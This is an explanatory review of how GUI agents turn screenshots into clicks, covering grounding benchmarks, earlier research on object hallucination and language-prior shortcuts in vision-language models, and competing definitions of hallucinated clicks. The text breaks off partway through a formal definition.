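# Hallucination and shortcut prediction in multimodal models that operate graphical interfaces

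## How does a model turn a screenshot into a click?

A GUI agent is a model that operates software through its graphical user interface (GUI) by clicking, typing and scrolling. A person gives it a task in ordinary words, such as booking a flight or changing a setting. At each step, the agent receives a screenshot and returns one action, until the task ends. These models are multimodal, meaning they accept images as well as text.

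Two of the mistakes these agents make are easy to confuse with bad aim. The first is clicking on something that isn't there. An agent told to press "Download invoice" on a page without such a button may still return a position. Researchers usually discuss this mistake as hallucination, though they disagree about which clicks the term covers. The second mistake, called a shortcut, is clicking on a real element for a bad reason. The model relies on a cue that often predicts the right answer but isn't what the instruction refers to. For example, an agent told to delete a draft email may click the "Drafts" folder instead of the bin icon because the word matches.

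Both mistakes arise between the screenshot and the click, so it helps to follow one instruction from start to finish. Suppose the screen is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, a gear icon sits near the top right corner, and the instruction is "open the settings".

### Cutting the picture into patches

The agent has to find the screen position of the element the instruction refers to, a task known as grounding. An element is any distinct item on the screen, such as a button, icon, text field or link. *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (Gou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that grounding is a major bottleneck for agents that work from pixels alone, since a single wrong position can leave an agent stuck and make the whole task fail.

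The model first cuts the screenshot into small squares called patches. *Attention-Driven GUI Grounding* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which uses the open model MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, gives 14 by 14 pixels as an example of a patch size. At that size, the largest square image this model accepts (1,344 pixels a side) makes 96 × 96 = 9,216 patches. An image encoder, itself a neural network, then turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises what the patch shows.

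A language model can't use these vectors directly. It splits text into short pieces called tokens and represents each token as a particular kind of vector. A connecting layer, the projector, converts the image vectors into that kind and usually reduces their number. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a grounding model of the same name, with 4 billion parameters, whose projector merges each two-by-two block of vectors into one. MiniCPM compresses its thousands of patches into a fixed number of image tokens.

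Screenshots are harder to encode than photographs. Gou and colleagues note that a screenshot often needs more than 1,000 pixels of resolution to be legible, while the LLaVA models they built on originally took 336-pixel images. Their grounding model, UGround, cuts the screenshot into as many as 36 slices of 224 by 224 pixels and encodes each one separately. The slices can cover a square of 1,344 by 1,344 pixels (six rows of six) or a tall phone screen of 896 by 2,016 (nine rows of four). A special token at the end of each row helps the language model track the image's shape. Patch size also limits how precisely a model can place a click, which matters most for small icons.

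### Writing the position as numbers

The language model now has one long sequence containing both the image vectors and the words "open the settings". Its layers combine the two through attention, a mechanism by which each position in the sequence draws information from the others in proportions set by training. If this works well, the position for "settings" draws heavily on the few patches that contain the gear. The model has to identify the gear from the pixels and what it learned about gears in training, because it isn't given a list of the buttons on the screen.

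Most grounding models then write the answer as they would write a sentence, one token after another. With *I* for the screenshot, *Q* for the instruction and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of an answer is

p(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ | *I*, *Q*) = p(*y*₁ | *I*, *Q*) × p(*y*₂ | *I*, *Q*, *y*₁) × … × p(*y*ₙ | *I*, *Q*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁).

The model normally writes the horizontal coordinate first, and the vertical one then depends on it. UGround writes pixel coordinates in ordinary numerals, while GroundAnything uses a thousand dedicated tokens, numbered 0 to 999, that mark steps across the width or height of the image. If one step is a thousandth of the side, a model that answers 969 and 37 for the gear has picked the point 0.969 × 1,920 ≈ 1,860 pixels from the left and 0.037 × 1,080 ≈ 40 pixels from the top. Ordinary software does this conversion and sends the mouse click.

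This format does not tie the coordinates to an element, so the pair 500, 500 is a well-formed answer on every screen, whatever is in the middle.

The software also has to know which coordinate scale the model uses, and a test that ignores this can produce misleading scores. *PointerBench* (2026), a benchmark for fine-grained clicking, scored the raw output of newly added Gemini and Qwen models without converting between scales. Claude Fable 5 averaged 83.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 0.2. A scale mismatch is a likelier explanation for Gemini's score than a leading 2026 model missing practically every target.

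Grounding does not strictly require a model to write its output from left to right, a practice carried over from text generation. Yu and colleagues converted their model into a second version that fills in blocks of 32 tokens, several tokens at a time. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of clicks in professional software, that version scored 75.96%, against 65.34% for the token-by-token version. It did worse on several other kinds of task, such as reading text in images.

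### Other routes to the same element

An agent can also choose what to click without using a screenshot. It can read a web page's HTML source code or the accessibility tree, a structured list of on-screen items that most operating systems keep and that screen readers for blind users rely on. The agent can then select an item such as "button 14: Settings" from a list. It can still select the wrong item, but its click won't land in the empty space between two buttons.

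These lists can be faulty, long or unavailable. Gou and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of the top million websites in which 95.9% of home pages had accessibility errors, with an average of 56.8 errors per page. They also cite a finding that HTML can take up to ten times as many tokens as a picture of the same page. *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Model in GUI World* (Lei, Gao and Shou, 2025) adds that structured text is not always available. A compromise known as Set-of-Mark draws numbered boxes on the screenshot, and the model answers with a number. Another program has to find the boxes first, and the model cannot choose an element which that program misses.

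Lei and colleagues still give the language model a screenshot, but a separate, smaller network with its own image encoder produces the coordinates. When an action needs a location, the language model writes a special position token, and the vector behind that token goes to the smaller network. That network returns a bounding box, the rectangle that encloses an element. In their example, the box for a flight option runs from 0.06 to 0.12 of the screen's width and from 0.15 to 0.20 of its height, and the click goes to (0.08, 0.175). The model in *Seg2Click* (2026) marks the individual pixels where a click would work.

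Xu and colleagues went further and ignored the model's written coordinates. They had MiniCPM describe the element in words, then measured how strongly each word attended to each patch. They kept only the strongest of the model's 1,024 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention mechanism), averaged the result into a map of the screen, and clicked the centre of the brightest region. On ScreenSpot, an easier test than ScreenSpot-Pro, this raised the same model's accuracy from 36.0% to 54.8% without further training. The network evidently held information about location that was missing from its written coordinates. The gain was very uneven. On mobile screens, the method found 88.3% of text targets but only 29.3% of icons and widgets.

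In one failure that looks much like a shortcut, the researchers averaged all the attention heads, and the prediction landed on the search icon instead of the target text, "Search artists, albums and more", inside an input field.

*MMBench-GUI* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents in which a single model both plans and clicks from modular agents, in which a general model plans and a specialist locates the element to click. In a modular agent, the planner might turn "open the settings" into "the gear icon at the top right", and the specialist gets only that description. On ScreenSpot, Gou and colleagues found that GPT-4o alone scored 18.3% and UGround alone 73.3%, while UGround with descriptions written by GPT-4o scored 81.4%. So GPT-4o could describe the right element far better than it could locate it. With a stronger version of UGround, adding GPT-4o's descriptions lowered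 the score from 86.3% to 84.0%.

### Learning from descriptions and elements

Grounding models learn from examples that each contain a screenshot, a description of one element on it, and that element's position. These examples are easy to collect from web pages, because the same page exists both as a picture and as code that gives the exact bounding box of every element. For UGround, the standard historical example, Gou and colleagues assembled 10 million elements on 1.3 million screenshots, the largest such collection at the time. About 9 million of the elements came from an automatic process run on web pages.

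Each of these elements needed a description that a person might use. The description came either from the page's code, such as the visible text or the accessibility label, or from an open multimodal model that was shown the element and wrote one ("hollow heart", for example). Hand-written rules then added positions, such as "at the top of the page" or "the input field labeled Birthday". The aim was to cover the ways people refer to things on a screen, by how they look, where they are and what they do. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions for another 408,000 elements, and the rest of the data came from existing datasets of web pages and Android screens. The expected answer was always the centre of the element.

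Lei and colleagues soon collected a larger set of 35 million annotations on half a million screenshots. They used templates to turn annotations into questions, so that a button labelled "go back" became a question about where to find the button for the previous page. Performance also depends on the base model. The original UGround and its 7-billion-parameter successor were trained on the same mixture of data, so the rise from 73.3% to 86.3% comes from the successor's newer base model.

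Later models often add a round of reinforcement learning. In GroundAnything, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, a program scores each one, and training makes the answers that score above average more likely. For pointing tasks, the score covers location, number of points, label and format.

Every UGround-style triplet ends with the position of an element that is on the screen. Training on these triplets teaches a model to locate elements, but includes no examples of descriptions that match nothing on the screen.

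### Scoring a click

The usual test is point-in-box accuracy. A click counts as correct only when it falls inside the target's bounding box (*GUI-Lens*, 2026). For a box with corners (*x*₁, *y*₁) and (*x*₂, *y*₂), the click (*x*, *y*) must satisfy *x*₁ < *x* < *x*₂ and *y*₁ < *y* < *y*₂.

If the gear's box runs from (1840, 20) to (1880, 60), the click at (1860, 40) falls inside it and counts as correct. A click at (1836, 40) lands four pixels to the left of the box and scores zero, the same as a click at (200, 900), at the other end of the screen. Accuracy is the share of items a model gets right, so a model that gets 1,216 out of 1,272 right has an accuracy of 95.6%.

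This measure is crude, though easy to compute and fairly objective. It treats a near miss, a click on a neighbouring button and a click on nothing as the same error. It is lenient in one respect, because the script that *Bel* (2026) applied reads only the point. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, often copied a fragment of the prompt where the name of the action belonged, and its answers still counted as clicks. Every item needs a box, and so has a target on the screen, which means the standard score can't register a click on an element that does not exist.

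### The ScreenSpot tests and their current scores

Three related benchmarks dominate the field. The first, ScreenSpot (Cheng et al., 2024), has 1,272 instructions for mobile, desktop and web screens. Human annotators wrote them, mostly by naming what an element does, such as "close" for the X that closes a window. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026) reports that ScreenSpot-V2 has the same number of items, with errors corrected and annotations redone.

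The third, *ScreenSpot-Pro*, is much harder. Its 1,581 items come from 23 professional applications across five industries and three operating systems. The displays are high-resolution and the targets are small. The *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* lists Photoshop, Visual Studio Code and the chip-design program Quartus II among the applications. At launch, the best model scored 18.9%.

That figure is now out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 92.7% for the company's new flagship model without tools. Yu and colleagues, who have no stake in the model, measured 93.17%. *GroundingPI* (2026) reports 97.88% for Astra on ScreenSpot-V2, but it seems to come from the same group, so it adds little as a check. *MHVF* (2026) collects results from other papers, including some for systems that crop and enlarge the screenshot before clicking.

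| Model | ScreenSpot-V2 (%) | ScreenSpot-Pro (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.88 | 93.17 | *GroundingPI* |
| GPT-5.5 with cropping | – | 87.9 | *MHVF* |
| Claude Fable 5 (measured on Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards) | – | 87.3 | OpenAI |
| KV-Ground-8B | – | 80.9 | *MHVF* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 76.9 | OpenAI |
| GroundAnything (4B) | 95.60 | 75.96 | Yu and colleagues |
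| Qwen3-VL-4B | – | 56.74 | *GroundingPI* |
| Seg2Click-9B | 94.10 | 55.22 | *Seg2Click* |
| GUI-R1-7B | – | 31.1 | *Bel* |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | – | 13.8 | *Bel* |

ScreenSpot-Pro scores vary very widely between models, and most experiments on hallucinated and shortcut clicks use small open models from the lower half of that range or closed models from 2024 and 2025. An error rate measured on one of these models can't be assumed to apply to Astra.

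Results also depend heavily on the procedure around the model. MHVF's collection lists OS-Atlas-7B, an older open model, at 31.0% with one cropping method and 49.7% with another.

On ScreenSpot-V2, by contrast, scores are now clustered near the maximum, and small differences mean little. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) examined 58 published comparisons between a new model and the strongest earlier model of its size. In 57% of them, the gap was at most 1.42 points, about as much as changing the random seed can produce. Models with nearly equal scores can also behave differently. GTA1 and Qwen3, which each have 7 to 8 billion parameters, scored 0.31 points apart, but on 8% of the items, or about a hundred clicks, one was right and the other wrong.

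## What did earlier work find about hallucination and shortcuts in vision-language models?

Vision-language models hallucinated and took shortcuts on photographs before developers used them to click on screens. These models take a picture and text and answer in text. They sometimes mention things that aren't in the picture, which researchers call object hallucination, and sometimes answer correctly without using the picture. Many GUI agents are vision-language models with extra training, so the photograph studies suggest which problems to look for on a screen.

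### Counting invented objects in captions

A captioning model gets a photograph and writes a sentence about it. The usual scores compare that sentence with captions that people wrote, so a caption can score well while naming something that isn't there. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure aimed at this fault. CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, has two versions:

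CHAIRᵢ = invented objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRₛ = captions with an invented object ÷ all captions

One model generated a caption describing a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the photograph contained no bench. One of the three objects the caption mentions is invented, so the caption's CHAIRᵢ is 1/3. CHAIRₛ counts the whole caption as one faulty caption.

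Automatic scoring requires a list of what each photograph contains. Rohrbach and colleagues took theirs from MSCOCO, a collection of photographs that people had captioned and labelled for 80 kinds of object. They accepted an object if it appeared in either the labels or the human captions, because both were incomplete. MSCOCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call "tables", and caption writers leave out much of what they see.

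Among the captioning models of 2018, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions contained an invented object, depending on the model. The rate usually rose when the test photographs combined objects in ways that the training photographs had not, for example from 8.4% to 11.3% for a model called TopDown. Training TopDown to maximise CIDEr, a common caption score, raised its CIDEr from 107.6 to 117.2 but also raised its share of captions with invented objects from 8.4% to 13.6%. A developer who looked only at CIDEr would have missed the increase in errors, and point-in-box accuracy could mislead about missing elements in the same way.

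Furniture made up 20 to 50% of the hallucinated objects, and every model but one hallucinated a dining table most often. Words such as "sitting" and "top" often came just before the table. A cat in the photograph tended to go with a hallucinated laptop, and a dog with a hallucinated chair.

To look for the source of these errors, Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. In one example, a captioner wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" about a picture without a fork. The image model didn't predict a fork, but the text model ranked it first. They then compared five versions of TopDown, most of them with parts removed. The versions that invented more objects made errors that matched the text model, while those that invented fewer matched the image model. This is a small sample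 from one captioner, but the result fits the idea that a model fills gaps in what it gets from the image with what usually comes next in a sentence.

### Asking about absent objects

Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, applied CHAIR to five newer models, each built around a large language model. LLaVA's captions mentioned an object that was not in the image 32.7% of the time when the prompt was to "generate a short caption", and 62.7% of the time when it was to give "a brief description". The rates for four older and smaller models were between 8.8% and 13.0%.

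The jump between the two prompts also shows a weakness in CHAIR, because its scores depend on how the prompt is worded. The second prompt produced longer captions (91 words on average, against 64), which leave more room for mistakes. LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT also reversed order on CHAIRᵢ when the prompt changed.

So Li and colleagues asked the models directly. Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), puts questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" about 500 MSCOCO photographs. Each photograph gets six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. POPE chooses the absent objects in one of three ways:

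- **Random:** any object that the photograph lacks.
- **Popular:** the objects that appear most often in the whole collection but not in this photograph.
- **Adversarial:** the objects that most often accompany the ones in this photograph. A picture of a plate and a knife might bring a question about a fork.

| Model (2023) | Accuracy, random (%) | Accuracy, popular (%) | Accuracy, adversarial (%) | "Yes" answers, adversarial (%) |
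|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 88.73 | 81.37 | 74.37 | 68.97 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 77.83 | 68.30 | 66.60 | 66.67 |
| LLaVA | 54.43 | 52.43 | 50.77 | 99.10 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 53.30 | 50.63 | 50.67 | 98.67 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.03 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 100.00 |

A program that always answers "yes" scores 50%, and three of the five models did little better. InstructBLIP did distinguish present from absent objects, but how reliable it looks depends on which absent objects the test asks about. Its published accuracy and recall imply that it said "yes" to about 16% of absent objects under random sampling, 31% under popular sampling and 45% under adversarial sampling.

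The captions showed the same pattern. In four of the models, roughly half of the objects hallucinated in an image were among the ten most frequent of MSCOCO's 80 object categories. These counts alone are weak evidence, because a model that often mentions tables has more chances to mention one wrongly. POPE largely avoids this problem because it uses one question per object.

One argument for POPE is less convincing because it rests on a test of LLaVA, which said "yes" to nearly everything. Li and colleagues reported that rewording the question barely changed LLaVA's POPE scores but changed its CHAIR scores a lot. A model that nearly always says "yes" scores about the same on POPE however the question is worded. Comparing models' answers with their captions is a better check. Of the 1,445 objects that MiniGPT-4 said were absent, only five appeared in its captions. For InstructBLIP, none of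 the 1,303 did.

### Three factors behind invented objects

*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared invented and real objects in MiniGPT-4's descriptions. It identified co-occurrence, uncertainty and position in the text as factors in hallucination.

Their co-occurrence score for two objects is the number of descriptions that mention both, divided by the number that mention the first plus the number that mention the second. If 100 descriptions mention a table, 50 mention a fork and 30 mention both, the score is 30 ÷ (100 + 50) = 0.2. A description's total is the sum of the scores between each invented object and every other object it mentions. Across 5,000 MSCOCO images, descriptions with invented objects had higher totals than descriptions without any, but this proves little because the formula, taken literally,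 gives every description without an invented object a total of zero. POPE's adversarial questions provide stronger evidence.

A word's uncertainty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A word with a probability of 0.9 scores about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.15 scores about 1.9. In descriptions of 200 images, the words for invented objects tended to have high uncertainty. In one case, MiniGPT-4 invented a window when no word was clearly the most likely. "Window" had a probability of 0.15 and "book" had 0.17.

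Zhou and colleagues measured a word's position by dividing its place in the description by the description's length. Invented objects clustered towards the end in 200 human-annotated descriptions, in a larger set of 5,000, and in short captions from other models. Rohrbach and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2018, with invented objects coming sixth on average in sentences of nine words.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that errors build up as the text grows, because each word depends on the words before it. An earlier experiment by Rohrbach and colleagues gives this some support. When they blocked TopDown from writing an invented object, the words that followed changed 47.3% of the time. But a description may also name obvious objects first and small or half-hidden ones last, which would produce more errors later in the text without any build-up.

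Zhou and colleagues also trained a second model to correct MiniGPT-4's descriptions, using all three factors to pick out suspicious words. This cut the share of faulty descriptions from 26.8% to 19.7%. When they left out any one factor, the share was between 21.2% and 22.6%, so each factor seems to help a little.

### Right answers without the picture

Shortcuts are harder to detect than invented objects because they often give right answers. If nearly every training photograph of a cow also shows grass, a model could learn to say "cow" whenever the background is green. It would do well on test photographs from the same collection but fail on a cow standing on a beach. A test can expose this shortcut only if it includes photographs where the shortcut and the proper rule give different answers.

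In visual question answering, where a model answers a question about a picture, the best-known shortcut is to ignore the picture. If most questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "yes", a model can learn to expect "yes" from the text alone. Researchers call this expectation a language prior.

A blind baseline answers questions without seeing the image, so anything it scores above chance comes from language priors, meaning regularities in the questions. *Yin and Yang* (2015) describes a very simple one for questions about clip-art scenes. During training, the program recorded the most common answer for each set of opening words, usually the first four. At test time, it gave the answer recorded for the new question's opening words.

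Contrastive pairs go further by making the shortcut fail. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) presents VQA v2, a dataset that matches every question with two similar photographs that have different answers. A model that ignores the picture answers both the same way, so it can get at most one right. Every model the researchers tried did significantly worse on VQA v2 than on the original dataset. The paired photographs can differ in more than the detail that matters. The clip-art study had tighter control because its workers edited a scene until the answer flipped. HallusionBench (2023) applied the same idea to charts, maps and optical illusions.

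Blind scores need some care. On a question with four options, guessing alone gets 25%. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this with

blind retention = (*a*_blind − *c*) ÷ (*a*_image − *c*),

where *a*_blind and *a*_image are the accuracies without and with the image and *c* is the accuracy of guessing. A model that scores 50% with the image and 40% without it seems to keep 80% of its accuracy. After correction for four options, it keeps (40 − 25) ÷ (50 − 25) = 60%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, two well-known benchmarks looked almost equally solvable without images (0.83 and 0.85) until the correction separated them (0.27 and 0.66).

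### Do current models still answer blind?

On many existing tests, vision-language models can answer questions correctly without seeing the images. *Same Reward, Different Skills* reports that after the researchers removed the images from one set of open-ended questions, Gemma-3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy and InternVL3-9B kept about half.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a larger and newer comparison, an exploratory run in which five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were asked 4,751 questions without the images. At least one model was right on 2,190 of them, or 46%. This figure should be discounted because it pools five models' answers, and guessing could account for many of the correct ones. About half the questions were multiple choice and another 536 were yes-or-no. On a yes-or-no question, five random guesses would include the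 right answer 97% of the time. GPT-5.5 also returned nothing in 79% of its attempts without the images.

A model's score without images also depends on whether the prompt mentions that the image is missing. In *MIRAGE* (2026), GPT-5.1 answered questions from three benchmarks without the images, and it scored lower on all three when told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. The paper attributes this to hidden patterns in the questions, which a model picks up when it behaves as if it had an image. The warning may instead just make the model more cautious. Either way, a test without images that tells the model to guess can underestimate how much the questions reveal their answers.

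Other new tests are hard to answer from language priors alone. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on 522 visual tasks with the pictures or videos and 6.6% without them. It answered only four tasks correctly on all three blind attempts. One correct guess was that a seated musician could not reach out and touch the conductor, which Astra justified with a distance it had no way of knowing. Removing the image also lowered models' scores by 34 to 61 percentage points on the reference questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026). A high blind score therefore depends as much on the test as on the model.

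### Where the error arises inside the model

A model could invent an object because its image encoder failed to capture what was in the picture or because the model failed to use what the encoder captured. Shang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Pixels to Tokens*, tried to separate these causes in MiniGPT-v2. They attached an object detector to the model's image encoder and compared the detector's output with the model's answers to 3,000 POPE questions. The model got 499 questions wrong. The detector was right on 308 of these (62%), so the encoder had captured enough information to answer them. The detector was also wrong on the other 191.

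Shang and colleagues raised accuracy from 83.3% to 88.8% by writing the detected objects and their bounding boxes into the prompt. They blame the projector, which passes image vectors to the language model, but their experiment doesn't rule out that the language model receives good vectors and uses them poorly. Their result resembles one that Xu and colleagues got on screenshots, where a model's attention located elements better than the coordinates it wrote.

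A popular explanation has been that the model pays too little attention to the image when it invents something. Recent measurements count against the simple version of this:

- *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) found that real and invented objects drew similar amounts of image attention in the layers where such attention peaks.
- In *HaloProbe* (2026), late layers sometimes gave more image attention to invented objects than to real ones.
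- *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) compared individual attention heads and found that the link between image attention and hallucination reversed from one test to another.

How attention moves between layers may be more informative than how much there is. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 5,000 photographs. In the middle layers, attention jumped around the image more when the model mentioned an object that wasn't there. They then greyed out the regions that received the most attention and recalculated the probability of the same word. If the probability hardly falls, the word probably didn't depend on the picture.

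In captions, a detector that used both signals ranked a random invented object above a random real one about 83% of the time, compared with 74% for the best alternative. On POPE questions, it beat a simple measure of the model's uncertainty by only about two points.

Other researchers changed a model's internals and watched the effect, which gives better evidence of cause. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, altered 32 attention heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 37% to 23%, but the share of real objects that the captions mentioned also fell, from 78% to 70%, so part of the gain may come from captions mentioning fewer objects. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a better tradeoff. Suppressing one pathway lowered accuracy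 by at most two points and, in the best case, cut object hallucination by 76%.

The study closest to a GUI agent's situation may be *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026), which examines prompts that contradict the picture, such as a question about a dog in a photograph without one. The researchers copied the activity of one attention head from a run without the contradiction into a run with it, and measured how much the model's preference for the false answer changed. Some heads increased that preference and others reduced it.

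All these measurements of invented objects come from fairly small open models or older ones, some from 2023. Open models have improved since then. The original LLaVA scored 50.77% on POPE's adversarial questions, while Shang and colleagues report 85.17% for LLaVA-1.5 on the same kind of question.

### What could carry over to screens

Most of what follows is conjecture, because the experiments above used photographs and answers in words.

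The tendency to say "yes" seems likely to carry over to models that operate graphical interfaces. An instruction such as "press Download invoice" implies that the button exists, much as a question about an absent dog implies that there is one. Researchers have since tested this directly by giving models instructions for elements missing from the screen.

Co-occurrence could matter even more on screens than in photographs, because designers follow conventions. A login form usually has a link for forgotten passwords, and a shopping cart usually has a checkout button. These expectations are useful, but they can mislead a model when the element is missing. If InstructBLIP's results carry over to screens, models will look safer on a test that asks about randomly chosen missing elements than on one that asks about missing elements the page would normally have.

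The word-matching shortcut in the "Drafts" example is rarely available in photographs. A blind baseline can't detect this shortcut, because the model has to read the screen to find the matching word. Contrastive pairs can detect it, and some researchers have built them for screens.

Pure guessing, however, should work much worse. The gear icon from the earlier example covers 1,600 of about 2.07 million pixels, so a random click would hit it about once in 1,300 tries. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Gemma-3 and InternVL3-9B scored zero on a grounding task without images, although they kept much of their accuracy on ordinary questions. This is only one task, and conventional layouts might still help a model that can't see the screen. For example, the top right corner is a good guess for "close" on a maximised window in Windows.

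Position in the text can have little effect when the answer is only two numbers. It could matter more for agents that write a long plan before they click, since an element invented early in the plan may affect everything after it.

An invented bench in a caption is a false word, but on a crowded screen, a click meant for a missing button can easily land on a different, real button and activate it. The mistaken click is also harder to diagnose. A reader can check the word "bench" against the photograph, but can't tell from the coordinates (1860, 40) which element the model was targeting, if any.

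## What counts as a hallucination when the answer is a click?

Before calling a click a hallucination, a researcher has to decide what the model was trying to click. Three research groups have based this decision on different evidence: how close the click is to the icons on the screen, whether the requested element exists, and what the model wrote before it clicked. The groups use similar terms, but their definitions of hallucination differ.

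Four terms help in comparing them. A near miss lands just outside the right element's box. A wrong-element click lands on a real element other than the one asked for. A stray click lands near no element, although the target is on the screen. An invented-element click is one given for an element that isn't on the screen.

### Sorting clicks by distance

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, call every wrong click a hallucination and sort these clicks by where they land. Ordinary benchmarks give only the target's bounding box, which isn't enough to sort the clicks, so the researchers made their own screens by placing icons at random on a Windows wallpaper and recording every icon's box.

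Their algorithm takes the click (*x*, *y*), the target's box, the boxes of the other icons and a distance threshold τ. It runs in a fixed order:

1. If the click is inside the target's box, it is a correct response.
2. Otherwise, compute the distance from the click to the target's box. If the distance is less than τ, the click is a biased hallucination.
3. Otherwise, compute the distance to each of the other icons. If any of these distances is less than τ, the click is a misleading hallucination.
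4. If no icon is that close, the click is a confusion hallucination.

The distance runs to the nearest point of the box. For a box with corners (*x*₁, *y*₁) and (*x*₂, *y*₂),

d*x* = max(*x*₁ − *x*, 0, *x* − *x*₂)

d*y* = max(*y*₁ − *y*, 0, *y* − *y*₂)

*d* = √(d*x*² + d*y*²).

The gear icon from the earlier example has a box from (1840, 20) to (1880, 60). For a click at (1836, 40), d*x* is the largest of 4, 0 and −44, which is 4, and d*y* is the largest of −20, 0 and −20, which is 0. The click is 4 pixels from the box, so if τ is 10 pixels, it is a biased hallucination.

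The threshold of 10 is an assumption, because Tao and colleagues don't report the one they used. A larger threshold puts more errors in the "biased" class, which makes the model's main problem look like poor aim.

The order of the steps also matters when icons are close together. Suppose another icon's box ended at *x* = 1835. A click at (1833, 40) would open that icon, but the click is only 7 pixels from the gear, so step 2 would label it biased before step 3 could compare it with the other icon. A crowded toolbar could produce many such cases.

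The class names also suggest causes that the algorithm doesn't measure. Tao and colleagues explain misleading hallucinations by distractors that look like the target or have a similar meaning, but the algorithm never compares the icons. If a click meant for the gear lands 60 pixels away on an unrelated icon, the algorithm still labels it a misleading hallucination.

Like point-in-box accuracy, the algorithm can't handle a click for an element that doesn't exist.

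### Separating confusion from fabrication

Zhang, Jing and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Easing Hallucinations for GUI Grounding*, instead define hallucinations relative to the request. In a confusion hallucination, the model clicks a distractor, an element that resembles or competes with the target, such as an icon for searching by camera when the target is the camera app. In a fabricated hallucination, the model gives plausible coordinates for something that isn't there, such as 17 November on a calendar that doesn't show that date.

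Tao and colleagues use "confusion" for a click that isn't near any icon, while Zhang and colleagues use it for a click on the wrong icon, which Tao and colleagues call "misleading". The two papers' confusion rates therefore measure different errors and shouldn't be compared directly.

GUI-HalluBench, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, fixes the type of each item in advance. About 40% of its 2,000 items have a target and a distractor, such as "Tennis" on a screen that also shows "Table Tennis". The other 60% ask for something that isn't on the screen. Each type has its own score:

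localization accuracy = correctly located targets ÷ all items with a target

rejection rate = refusals ÷ all items with a missing element.

These scores are useful for ranking models, but neither gives the exact rate of the hallucination it stands for. Localization accuracy, like point-in-box accuracy, treats all misses the same, whether or not the click lands on the distractor. The rejection rate counts an answer as a refusal only if it contains no coordinates and indicates that the element is missing or can't be found, so an empty answer counts as a failure even though it wouldn't click on anything.

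### Reading what the agent wrote

Many agents write a short piece of reasoning before each action. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this reasoning to work out why open agents failed on existing datasets of phone tasks, and groups the failures into four types of perception error and four types of reasoning error.

| Type | What the agent gets wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception: state | The condition of the whole screen | Typing into a field that isn't active |
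| Perception: existence | Whether an element is there | Clicking a "back arrow" in an empty corner |
| Perception: attribute | An element's look, function or way of responding | Tapping an icon beside a slider that needs dragging |
| Perception: relation | How elements relate to each other or to the screen | Picking the wrong cell in a timetable |
| Reasoning: instruction | The instruction for the current step | Opening settings when told to click the first slide |
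| Reasoning: context | Consistency with the history, the permitted actions or its own reasoning | Describing one action and performing another |
| Reasoning: logic | Whether a conclusion follows | Going back to find meeting details for no valid reason |
| Reasoning: fact | Knowledge of the outside world | Taking Parinacota, in Chile, for Paris |

The existence type applies only when the agent, in its reasoning, names something that isn't on the screen. If the agent names a real element but clicks somewhere pointless, the error is usually one of attribute or relation. Overlooking an element also counts as an attribute error, because Jin and colleagues think the agent probably found the element and misidentified it.

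The types are hard to apply consistently. Jin and colleagues accept up to three types per error. They tested several models as judges against labels assigned by people. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of them, was right 89.8% of the time about whether an answer contained a hallucination, but picked an accepted type only 81.4% of the time. For Qwen3-VL-Plus, the figures were 76.0% and 60.0%. Even these figures may be a little generous, because the researchers revised their own original labels after seeing the judges' answers. They went back to cases that several judges had got wrong and added the judges' answer to the accepted types if all the researchers found it reasonable.

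### Worse than the best available choice

Jin and colleagues also give a formal definition, which covers every action and not only clicks. Let *s* be the information the agent has, consisting of the instruction, the current screenshot and the record of earlier steps. Let π(*a* | *s*) be the probability the agent gives to action *a*. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total reward to expect from taking action *a* and then acting as well as the available information allows. If *a*\* is the action with the highest *Q*, then *a* is a hallucinated action when both of these hold:

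π(*a* | *s*) > π(*a*\* | *s*)

*Q*(*s*, *a*\*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) > δ

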